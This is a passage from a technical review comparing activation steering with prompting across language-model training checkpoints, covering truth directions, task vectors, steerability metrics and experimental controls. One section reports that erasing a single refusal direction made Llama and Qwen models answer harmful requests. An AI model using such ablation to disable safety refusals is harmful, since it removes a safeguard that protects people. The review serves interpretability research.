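To watch a direction form, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example of a true sequence is "France's capital, Paris, Italy's capital, Rome". In a false sequence, both attributes were random. In the main experiment, 99% of the sequences were true.

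The first pair therefore shows whether the model should rely on memory for the second. After "France's capital, Rome", the model should be less confident that the text will name Italy's capital correctly. Real text may have a similar pattern. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were spread at random.

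The model learned the facts within 1,000 batches of training, completing more than 99% of true sequences correctly. At that point, it was just as confident in what it had memorized after a false pair as after a true one. At about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly detect whether the first pair was true, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after false pairs.

The probe worked only after normalization, the step that rescales an activation to a standard length. Before that step, the model adds the attribute it expects for the subject and subtracts the one it reads. Here is a simplified version with three numbers. The first is always 1, the second tracks Paris and the third tracks Rome:

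| Text | Before normalization | Length | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital, Paris | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| France's capital, Rome | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | (0.33, 0.67, −0.67) |
| Italy's capital, Paris | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | (0.33, −0.67, 0.67) |

Before normalization, the two false texts average (1, 0, 0), the same as the activation for the true text. No linear probe can separate true from false, and the difference in means is zero, so it gives no direction for steering. After normalization, the first number is 1 for the true text and 0.33 for the false ones, and the difference in means is (0.67, 0, 0). Ravfogel and colleagues similarly proved that, in a simplified version of their transformer with the weight pattern it learns, true and false texts are linearly separable only after normalization. Normalization also sharpens the model's next prediction after a true pair,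 because dividing by a smaller length makes the rest of the activation larger.

The delay probably reflects how little the model gains from tracking truth. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is true lowers the average loss on the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, where ρ is the share of true sequences. The gain is 1 bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Raising ρ did delay the separation. It still formed at 99.9%, but not at 100% when the team trained all parts of the model. Training data can therefore determine when a direction forms, and whether it forms at all.

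This result is weaker evidence for a lag between prompting and steering than it seems. The model recalled facts early, but recalling a fact doesn't require a truth direction. Losing confidence after a falsehood does use the direction, and the model began doing that when the direction formed. For anger to show a lag, a model would have to express anger without using an anger direction, then form the direction later. That could happen, but the toy model doesn't demonstrate it.

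The two steps also blur in a larger model. The team tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on facts that followed either true or false statements:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUC of the truth probe | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
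| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

All three measures rose together for most of training, although the extra uncertainty kept growing after recall had nearly leveled off. The paper suggests that the steps overlap because a real model is continually trained on new facts. It found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia. The toy model therefore shows one way a truth direction can form, but real models may form one differently.

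The steering experiment used a fully trained Llama 3 8B, not the Pythia checkpoints. Putting two false sentences before a fact cut the probability of the right answer to less than a quarter of what it was after two true sentences. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again.

### How often a model needs to see a fact

The amount of relevant training text may also decide when a usable direction appears. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation with one linear map:

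o ≈ W·s + b

Here, s is a middle-layer activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They estimated the map's W and b from eight examples, then used the map to edit s so that the model would give another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. They recorded how often this worked.

The edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough in the training text. The threshold was an average of about 1,000 joint appearances per subject-object pair for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made little difference when a relation reached the threshold during training. Common relations already had good linear maps at the first OLMo checkpoint tested, after 41 billion tokens.

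On this account, the delay between a model learning a relation and edits being able to control it varies by relation, and for a rare relation the edits may never work reliably. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time after five worked examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the whole training set. If 1,000 appearances were necessary, the model would need almost 50 times as much similar text.

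However, accuracy far exceeded control in only two of the 24 relations. The reverse occurred at one checkpoint for matching foods to countries, where edits worked 65% of the time and accuracy was 42%. By the end of training, the two measures differed by an average of no more than 11 percentage points.

Merullo and colleagues measured frequency but didn't change it, so something else about common facts might make them easier to edit. Their linear map also gives a different result for each subject, which makes it more flexible than a steering vector. Frequency seems a poor explanation for the reported lag in steering CrystalCoder toward anger, because even in a training set with a lot of code, angry writing must be far more common than sentences that pair a particular star with its constellation.

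### Copying first, task vectors later

A closer parallel to that lag comes from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives examples of a task. Shown "hot, cold; big, small; fast", a model may continue with "slow". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two kinds of attention head that could be responsible:

- An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it.
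- A function-vector head carries a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can add this summary to a run without useful examples and get the model to perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads with a small test of controllability. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the score of the right answer rose.

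In seven Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started rising when the induction heads appeared, so prompting with examples had some effect for about 15,000 steps, or a tenth of training, before reusable task vectors emerged.

Many of the heads that became function-vector heads were good at copying early in training, then got worse at it as their task summaries improved. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that copying is a stepping stone to summarizing the task. This would mean that models perform these tasks partly by copying early in training and mostly by using a task vector later. In fully trained models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that weren't also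 strong function-vector heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads did much more damage.

They also consider the possibility that some heads act as both copying heads and function-vector heads, and that their copying scores fall only because they take on other work. This is hard to reconcile with the damage caused by disabling function-vector heads that do little copying. The stepping-stone idea also has a problem, because some function-vector heads never had high copying scores.

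The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because part of the later rise in function-vector scores could come from the models getting better at the tasks. A task summary can restore the right answer only if the rest of the model can act on it. The study also used only eight checkpoints per model. It tested complete task vectors only in finished models, where adding the vector recovered most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B.

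### Readable but not aligned with the output

Even when a direction exists, it may not lead to the right words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures this by applying the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer, a technique called the logit lens. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the correct next word comes out on top. Billa then repeated the test with a small neural network that could adjust the activation before the output matrix read it. Together, the two results divide concepts into three groups, or regimes:

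| Output matrix alone | With the small network | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The model hasn't represented the concept yet, so no steering method will work |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information is present but not aligned with the output, so a difference in means will fail and a nonlinear method might work |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | A difference in means will work |

Sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" moved from one group to another across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 5, the small network gave the right next word for 91% of prompts, while the output matrix alone gave it for none. The matrix reached 60% at layer 20 and 71% at layer 24. An ordinary linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, so it didn't help choose where to steer. Steering at the probe's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.4 percentage points, compared with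 35 points at the best layer for steering.

The reasoning behind this measure is that later layers largely pass along whatever researchers add to the residual stream. The effect on a word's score is then roughly

change in score ≈ u·d

where u is the word's row in the output matrix and d is the steering vector. If d is at right angles to u, it won't make the word more likely, even if it perfectly separates the examples. This seems to be what happened with even and odd numbers. When Billa read the steering vector through the output matrix, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd". Steering changed the word's probability by less than one percentage point.

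Billa compared each concept's best output-matrix score with its largest steering effect, using up to 24 pairs of words. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Some of that agreement is trivial, because many concepts scored almost zero on both measures. Among concepts with an output-matrix score above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Across more varied tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18 and could have been due to chance. Billa attributes this weak correlation to differences in the tasks' formats and number of possible answers, which the paired words were designed to remove.

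The test also covers only single-token answers. The predictor and the outcome both concern the score that the output matrix gives one word, so they have a built-in connection. Angry replies can use thousands of different words, and a high score for "angry" wouldn't necessarily make a reply angry. Billa suggests averaging over several tokens or adding up the scores of related words, but leaves systematic tests to later work.

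A vector can also work without pointing toward an answer, as Nadaf's task vectors seemed to. In five cases, neither of Nadaf's readouts found the answer. Billa would predict that nothing works in such cases, which looks too strong even allowing for the weakness of Nadaf's probe. Output alignment seems to matter most for vectors that directly promote a word.

It is unclear whether training fixes poor alignment between a model's middle layers and its output matrix. In Billa's Pythia results, the number of concepts readable through the output matrix rose with model size and then leveled off, but these results compare models of different sizes, not checkpoints from training. Pretraining rewards correct final predictions, so it does not directly push the middle layers to align with the output matrix as long as later layers can do the conversion.

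### What a constant vector leaves out

A prompt can affect every later token at every layer, and its effect can depend on the text that follows, while a steering vector adds the same numbers each time. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how much of a prompt's effect could be reproduced by adding a fixed vector. They gave models the same stories with different instructions, such as naming the topic or naming the emotion, and recorded the activation at the last token of the input.

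They then looked for a single rule that would turn the activations under the topic prompt into those under the emotion prompt. The simplest rule added a constant, which is the same as steering with a difference in means. Others could rotate and rescale the activations. An affine map multiplied the activation by a matrix before adding a constant, and the most flexible rule was a small neural network. They tested three language models and three models that also take images, and measured all results on texts or images not used to fit the rules.

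The constant accounted for the largest share of the change in activations, especially in early layers, but it can still account for little of the change in behavior. Suppose a new instruction shifts one story's activation by (2, 1) and another's by (2, −1). The best constant is the average, (2, 0), which accounts for 80% of the total squared change. If the model's answer depends only on the second number, adding this constant does not affect the answer.

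A constant also can't regroup the stories, because it leaves the difference between any two activations unchanged:

(h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂

Stories with the same emotion formed tighter groups under the emotion prompt, particularly in later layers. The affine map was the simplest rule Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried that came close to reproducing these new groups. It can do this because the change it makes to a story's activation h, (M − I)·h + b, depends on h.

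To test the effect on behavior, they put the transformed activations into runs that still had the original prompt. Adding the constant alone moved the answers substantially toward the new task. More flexible rules made the answers more accurate, although the neural network did little better than the affine map. This fits with Heyman and Vandeputte's success in letting steering strength vary by token.

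The test changed only one layer at one token position, and the instructions were short. Long instructions, or instructions that matter late in a response, could be harder to imitate even with an affine map.

A constant push has trouble enforcing rules about a whole response. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) included five such rules in *RealControlBench*: write in lowercase, use exactly one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with the words "Hope this helps!" They built the steering directions from 1,014 questions, each with and without the instruction, and tested them on another 1,014 questions without the instruction. All three models followed the rules better when prompted than when steered by any method. The fixed ending, like the exact words in SteerEval, is probably hard to steer because it should appear only once.

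The benchmark also covers agents that must decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, a PCA vector scored slightly higher than prompting on the decision, at 42.0% compared with 40.5%, but only 16.25% on the follow-up, compared with 24.5% for prompting. A fixed vector may be enough to change one choice, while the right next step depends on what the user has asked for and how they reply. The scores are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that steering made the model worse at the task in general.

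### One direction for some refusals, more than five for others

Several directions might control a behavior when one can't. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They call the smallest sufficient number the behavior's steering dimensionality. Adding those directions should make a model refuse, erasing them should make it stop, and using more directions should help little.

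They compared two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. In one, the model refused a harmful request because of its safety training. In the other, it followed an instruction to refuse everything, including harmless questions about topics like nuclear fusion. For each kind, they extracted one, two, three or five directions from 200 pairs of examples.

One direction was enough to control safety refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made them answer harmful ones. Directions from different extraction methods often worked about equally well, so a model may have more than one usable direction.

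Asking a model to refuse everything works well, but the resulting general refusal is difficult to remove from inside the model. Erasing five directions from Llama didn't stop it from refusing in any of the four test settings. Erasing five from Qwen changed its refusals but made its responses less coherent. Intervening on the safety direction did little to stop refusals that came from the instruction.

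The instruction may be harder to override because it stays in the prompt, where later layers and tokens can still use it after researchers erase part of the activations in the middle layers. But Wang and colleagues also built the two sets of directions differently. They took the safety directions from activations at the end of a request, just before the model would answer. They took the general directions from the end of a finished response, where the activations may reflect the fact that the model refused more than the cause of the refusal. Directions taken from a better position might control both kinds of refusal, so the failure doesn't yet show that general refusal needs more than five dimensions.

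### A lag or a lasting gap?

The explanations predict different things about further training:

| Explanation | Would more training close the gap? | What should work in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| A usable linear direction forms late | Yes, unless the training data rarely need it | Possibly copying activations from a prompted run, but no constant vector |
| The direction isn't aligned with the output | Only if alignment improves | A different direction or layer, or a nonlinear method |
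| The prompt's effect depends on the context | Not for a constant vector | A change that depends on the input and token |

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could try to reproduce the effect of the same prompt at a series of training checkpoints, once with a constant vector and once with an affine map. If the behavior depends on context, the map should work wherever the prompt does, while the constant vector should fail throughout training. If a direction forms late, the constant vector should start working partway through training, at about the time a linear probe can first detect the behavior well. If poor output alignment is the problem, the probe should work much earlier than steering, which should start working only when the output matrix can also decode the behavior.

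The affine map would need careful testing on new examples, because for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers its matrix has almost 17 million entries and could easily fit only the examples used to build it. Researchers should also optimize a constant vector directly for its effect on the output. If that vector works at a checkpoint where the difference in means fails, a usable direction already existed and the usual method missed it.

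No study described here has made this full comparison, but existing results favor some explanations for particular behaviors. A constant vector eventually made CrystalCoder's output angry, so context dependence can't by itself explain why earlier attempts failed. The direction could have formed late, or the early vector could have been poor. Context dependence is a more plausible explanation for exact words and imitations of public figures, and more pretraining wouldn't remove it.

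## How can the gap be measured?

To measure the gap, researchers need to compare prompting and steering at the same checkpoint, on the same inputs and with the same definition of success. They could build a fair test from parts of published studies:

1. Divide the inputs into three sets: one for building vectors and writing prompts, one for choosing the best of each, and one for the final test.
2. At each checkpoint, try several prompts, and try several vectors at different layers and strengths.
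3. Keep the best prompt and the best vector that stay within a fixed limit on capability cost.
4. Run the final test with no intervention, with the prompt, with the vector and with control vectors. Have one judge score all the outputs without knowing which is which.
5. Look at the full results across training before choosing a threshold for success.

### One judge and one set of questions

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) ran much of the fourth step on two finished Llama models. They asked each model 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while trying to give its answers one of 14 qualities, such as humor or empathy. They tested a prompt, a steering tool that adjusts sparse autoencoder features, both together, and neither. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated every answer for the intended quality and for coherence.

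On the 8-billion-parameter model, the average behavior rating was 2.78 out of 5 with no intervention, 2.98 with the prompt and 3.34 with steering. Steering raised the rating most, but it also cut the share of correct answers to 46%, compared with 66% for the prompt, and halved the coherence rating.

The runs with no intervention show how much room there was for improvement. Answers to academic questions already sounded professional, with a rating of 4.9, so neither method could add much, while humor started at 1.0 and had more room to rise. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the prompt raised the average over all 14 qualities by only 0.02. The gain may be small because the prompt was weak or because the answers already had some of those qualities. Researchers should therefore report each behavior separately.

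Using one judge doesn't help if the judge is unreliable. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an automatic judge with three human raters on free-form answers. The judge's macro-F1, a measure of agreement that averages over the rating categories, was 0.562 out of 1, below the paper's standard. Steered text is often stranger than prompted text, so a judge could also make more mistakes on one than on the other. The human check should therefore include both steered and prompted text.

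### From scores to steerability

The simplest measure of a vector's effect is the change from the unsteered score:

Δ = (score of checkpoint M with a vector from checkpoint R) − (score of checkpoint M alone)

Moskvoretskii and colleagues define the change produced by steering using two checkpoints, because the steering vector can come from a different checkpoint than the one being steered. For the change produced by prompting, they replace the vector with a prompt. The gap at a checkpoint is the prompted change minus the steered change.

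This measure depends on a single steering coefficient. Daniel Tan and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), instead defined steerability as the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the scores at several coefficients:

S = Σ(c − c̄)(m − m̄) / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is a coefficient, m is the average score at that coefficient, and c̄ and m̄ are the averages of each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope uses more of the data than a single change does, but very different vectors can have the same slope, as these invented scores show:

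| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Vector B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Vector C | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

Vector A works fully at any strength, B works only at the highest, and C improves gradually but never reaches 20.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) found that this kind of summary can mislead. Pinto steered models in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model uses tools over several turns. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect in the agent setting ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat, depending on the coefficient. Pinto instead fits an S-curve to the scores at many strengths and reports its midpoint, the strength at which the vector has half its full effect. For Gemma 3 12B, the midpoint was 2,320 in chat and 1,434 in the agent setting, so in the agent setting,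 steering 62% as strong was enough to reach half the full effect.

Midpoints would be just as useful for comparing checkpoints. Suppose the midpoint for anger falls from 80 to 40 during training while the full effect stays the same. A study that used only a coefficient of 60 would find that steering started to work partway through. The full curves would show that steering had always worked but had needed a larger coefficient early on.

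The fit has to leave out strengths at which the output becomes incoherent. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo-2-7B, the effect in the agent setting was almost complete at a strength of 30 but had vanished by 43 as the output degraded. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37, within this decline, and suggested that the agent setting needed an intervention about 20 units stronger than chat did. But the effect first reached the halfway point at a strength about 4 units weaker than in chat. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

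### The behavior-capability frontier

A strong enough intervention can produce almost any measured change in behavior if damage to the model's capabilities is ignored. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) set a limit on that damage, then looked for the largest change in behavior within it. Raj calls the results for different limits a behavior-capability frontier.

Raj tested seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The behavior score came from two-choice questions. It was the average probability of the answer that showed the behavior, counting only the two choices:

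probability = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

where z₁ is the model's score for that answer and z₂ is its score for the other one. The procedure had four stages:

1. **Choose a layer.** Build a difference-in-means vector at every layer and try each with coefficients of +1 and −1. Search the nine layers around the best one with nine coefficients from −2 to 2. Keep the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions.
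2. **Measure the damage.** At that layer, test every coefficient on MMLU and on two other benchmarks, for science questions and common sense.
3. **Choose a coefficient.** Keep the one with the largest change in behavior, provided that no benchmark loses more than the budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj compared the budget with the low end of a 95% confidence interval, not with the average loss.
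4. **Freeze and test.** Fix the layer and coefficient, then repeat both measurements on new questions.

The four models, seven behaviors and two directions (more or less of the behavior) gave 56 cases. When no coefficient was both useful and within budget, the procedure left the model unsteered.

| Budget | Cases with a usable coefficient | Cases that also passed on new questions | Share that passed |
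|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The changes in behavior carried over to new questions. Across the 109 different settings that the procedure chose, the average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Most failures came from losing too much capability. With the 1-point limit on capability loss, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

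Some of those failures are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a vector changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 1.1 points below zero, so the vector fails the 1-point test. Avoiding such failures under a strict limit on lost accuracy requires a large benchmark.

The 3-point settings stayed within the budget, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, still fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Control over two-choice answers also didn't always carry over to free writing. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering either toward or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score. Raj didn't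 check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

Two changes would make this procedure suitable for measuring the gap. First, prompts should be evaluated with the same capability tests as vectors, because a prompt that makes a model rude may also make it worse at math. Second, early checkpoints need a different measure of damage. A model that is still guessing on MMLU can't lose much accuracy, however badly the vector disrupts it, so it would be better to limit the loss of coherence or of the ability to predict ordinary text.

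### What the controls rule out

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Any push of that size has the effect | The vector may disrupt the model more than a random one does |
| Random directions that disturb unrelated text equally | General disruption causes the effect | Something else that the examples share may cause it |
| Vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels | The effect comes from the examples or the recipe, whatever the labels | Some shuffled vectors nearly match the real one |
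| Strength scaled to the activation norm | The same coefficient was a bigger push at one checkpoint | Checkpoints may tolerate different amounts of steering |
| Several ways of building the vector | A failure came from one poor recipe | All the recipes may share a flaw |
| Vectors moved between checkpoints | A failure came from poor examples at an early checkpoint | The direction may have changed during training |

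Shuffled labels are a weaker control than they seem. Suppose four pairs of examples all differ by (1, 0). Swapping the labels of one pair gives an average difference of (0.5, 0), and scaling this to the original length gives the original vector. The more consistent the pairs are, the more often this happens, and adding pairs doesn't prevent it.

Luo and colleagues measured the problem with an anti-sycophancy vector in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They adjusted every vector to disturb predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. None of 320 random directions beat the real vector, but four of 320 shuffled vectors did, which was enough for the real vector to fail their test. All four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the real vector. About a quarter of the shuffled vectors exceeded 0.5, while the random directions were almost at right angles to the real vector.

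The real vector therefore failed partly because the test compared it with near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues kept the negative result, but they warn that failing the test isn't evidence that a vector has no specific effect. Raj's results fit this explanation. The real vectors beat nearly all of their random controls in 96% of settings, but nearly all of their shuffled controls in only 72%. Researchers who use shuffled vectors should report how closely the shuffled vectors match the real one.

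Scaling vectors to the norm and searching for the best layer matter most when researchers compare different models or checkpoints. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* describes a false trend in which steerability seemed to rise steadily with size across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The trend depended on using unscaled vectors, a score based on one token, and a fixed layer and strength. Correcting any one of these choices removed it.

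With a fixed layer and strength, even scaled vectors gave erratic results, passing the paper's tests for 25% to 88% of concepts depending on the model. When the researchers chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the vectors passed for at least 71% of concepts in every model. The confidence interval for the corrected trend was wide, so a moderate rise with model size is still possible. A study of training could produce a false trend in the same way if it used the same layers and strength at every checkpoint, as She and colleagues did.

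Trying several ways of constructing a vector is useful because more than one vector can produce the same behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied vectors that make a model treat a codename, such as "City 12345", as a real thing, such as London. The obvious way to construct one is to subtract the activations for the codename from those for London. Vectors found by training usually pointed in very different directions from those found by subtraction, and often from one another when training started from different random values.

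### Trying a late vector on an early checkpoint

Adding a vector from a later checkpoint to an earlier one directly tests whether an early failure came from a poor vector. Suppose an anger vector built 40% of the way through training doesn't make that checkpoint produce angry text, but a vector from the end of training does. The checkpoint's weights are the same in both cases, so it must already have been able to turn the later vector's direction into angry text. The method used to build the early vector failed to find that direction.

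If the late vector fails, the result is less clear, because the early checkpoint may have no usable direction for anger, or its direction may differ from the later one. In OLMo-3, the earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Researchers should also test late vectors for other traits, to check whether late vectors change the text in a similar way regardless of trait.

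There is some evidence that steering vectors trained on a later version of a model can partly work on an earlier one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve reasoning in related models. On one Qwen 2.5 base model, vectors from the later instruction-tuned and math versions gave 38% and 32% of the improvement that the base model's own vectors gave. These were all finished models, however, not pretraining checkpoints.

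In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) provide closer evidence that a poor choice of direction can look like a late onset. Their prompts paired several names with tasks, added distracting words and asked for the task that went with one name. When a Pythia model answered wrongly, they pushed its activations away from the answer it gave and toward another, which was either the correct answer or the one a probe read from the activations. The table gives the percentage of errors that each push corrected.

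| Model and training step | Toward the correct answer | Toward the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, step 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, step 8,000 | 80.2 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, step 143,000 | 88.9 | 64.2 | 7.7 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, step 1,000 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, step 8,000 | 45.8 | 16.4 | 3.3 |
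| 6.9 billion parameters, step 143,000 | 87.4 | 54.9 | 8.2 |

At step 8,000, pushes toward the correct answer already fixed 80% of the smaller model's errors, but someone who tested only pushes toward the probe's answer would have concluded that the model was still hard to control. The two kinds of push are identical whenever the probe is right, so the whole difference comes from cases where the probe chose the wrong answer. In the larger model, pushes toward the correct answer also became much more effective after step 8,000, so choosing the target better wouldn't have removed the delay.

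Counting only corrected errors hides the harm to answers that were already right. Steering the smaller model with the probe lowered its overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

### A worked example of a lag

The numbers in this example are invented. At five checkpoints, researchers measure how often a model shows a behavior with the best prompt and with the best steering vector:

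| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when prompted | 10% | 55% | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| Success when steered | 5% | 25% | 45% | 60% | 82% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 5 | 30 | 25 | 18 | 3 |

If success means showing the behavior at least half the time, prompting first succeeds 40% of the way through training and steering first succeeds at 80%, so the lag is 40% of training. If success means showing it at least 80% of the time, the same model and data give a lag of zero, because both methods first succeed at the final checkpoint.

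The spacing of the checkpoints makes the lag uncertain. Under the 50% threshold, prompting began to succeed somewhere between 20% and 40% of training, and steering somewhere between 60% and 80%, so the lag could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of training. Drawing straight lines between the checkpoints gives an estimate of 29%. Sampling error in the success rates adds more uncertainty. If steering's 45% success rate at the 60% checkpoint came from 200 outputs, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 52%, so steering might already have passed the threshold by then.

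The 50% threshold also makes steering seem to start suddenly. The steered success rate rises fairly steadily, by 15 to 22 points per checkpoint, but the verdicts are "no, no, no, yes, yes".

A second threshold can be hidden inside the success rate itself. Suppose a judge scores each steered output from 0 to 100, and an output counts as angry if it scores above 50. If the scores at each checkpoint follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, a steady rise in the average becomes a jump in the success rate:

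| Checkpoint | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average anger score | 30 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 62 |
| Outputs that count as angry | 0% | 1% | 21% | 79% | 99% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect in claims that larger models suddenly gain new abilities, and recommends replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones where possible. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows that requiring an output to meet several criteria at once makes the jump steeper. If an output must be angry, coherent and relevant, and has an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, it passes 12.5% of the time. Raising each chance to 90% raises the pass rate to 73%.

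Some sudden changes do not come from the scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition from different random starting points. The models' results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure, the largest error on any one token. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cites sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations during single training runs.

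For CrystalCoder, the sharp rise was in anger ratings given by ChatGPT, not in a pass rate, which makes a hidden threshold less likely but doesn't rule it out. The behavior ratings that Sprejer and colleagues collected clustered at 1 and 5, the ends of their scale. If ChatGPT's anger ratings were also mostly extreme, their average would behave much like a pass rate. The full distribution of ratings at each checkpoint would show whether they were.

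### Can a cheap measurement replace the full test?

Testing many vectors at many checkpoints is expensive, so a measurement that predicted steerability from activations alone would be useful. Bhattarai and Alhanai, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, had the most success with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behavior + total variance without it)

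Here v is the difference in means, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation. In the toy model from the start of this report, v was (2, 0), so ‖v‖² is 4. The angry texts have variances of 0.25 in x and 2.25 in y, and the calm texts have 0.25 and 6.25. These add up to 9, so the SNR is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the texts all had the same formality, the variance in y would be zero and the SNR would be 8.

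Across six chat models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, the correlation between SNR and the steerability slope was 0.76. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models, and stayed at 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets or between layers. A correlation of 0.76 means SNR accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. SNR is therefore useful for choosing which vectors to test first, but it isn't enough to conclude that a behavior is uncontrollable.

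Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behavior. SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. A low SNR may therefore mean that the model has a direction for the behavior but the examples gave a poor estimate of it.

Their study covers only difference-in-means vectors and multiple-choice answers, and they didn't check whether steering made free writing less fluent. They also point out that a third factor could cause both high SNR and high steerability. If the vectors kept their original lengths, part of the correlation could come from length alone, because a longer v raises the SNR and changes the activations more per unit of coefficient. No one has shown that SNR can predict when a behavior becomes steerable during pretraining.

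The alternatives also have problems. ID scores can rise just because activations grow, the angle between the detection and control directions depends on which detector researchers choose, and Billa's output-matrix score covers only single-token answers. Cosine similarity between vectors also predicts side effects poorly. When Raj steered one behavior and measured another, the similarity between the two behaviors' vectors correlated with the effect at only 0.29.

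### What success and failure show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims about a model's internals to evidence. The levels are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their running example is refusal:

- **Association:** A probe predicts when the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable, but not that the model uses the information.
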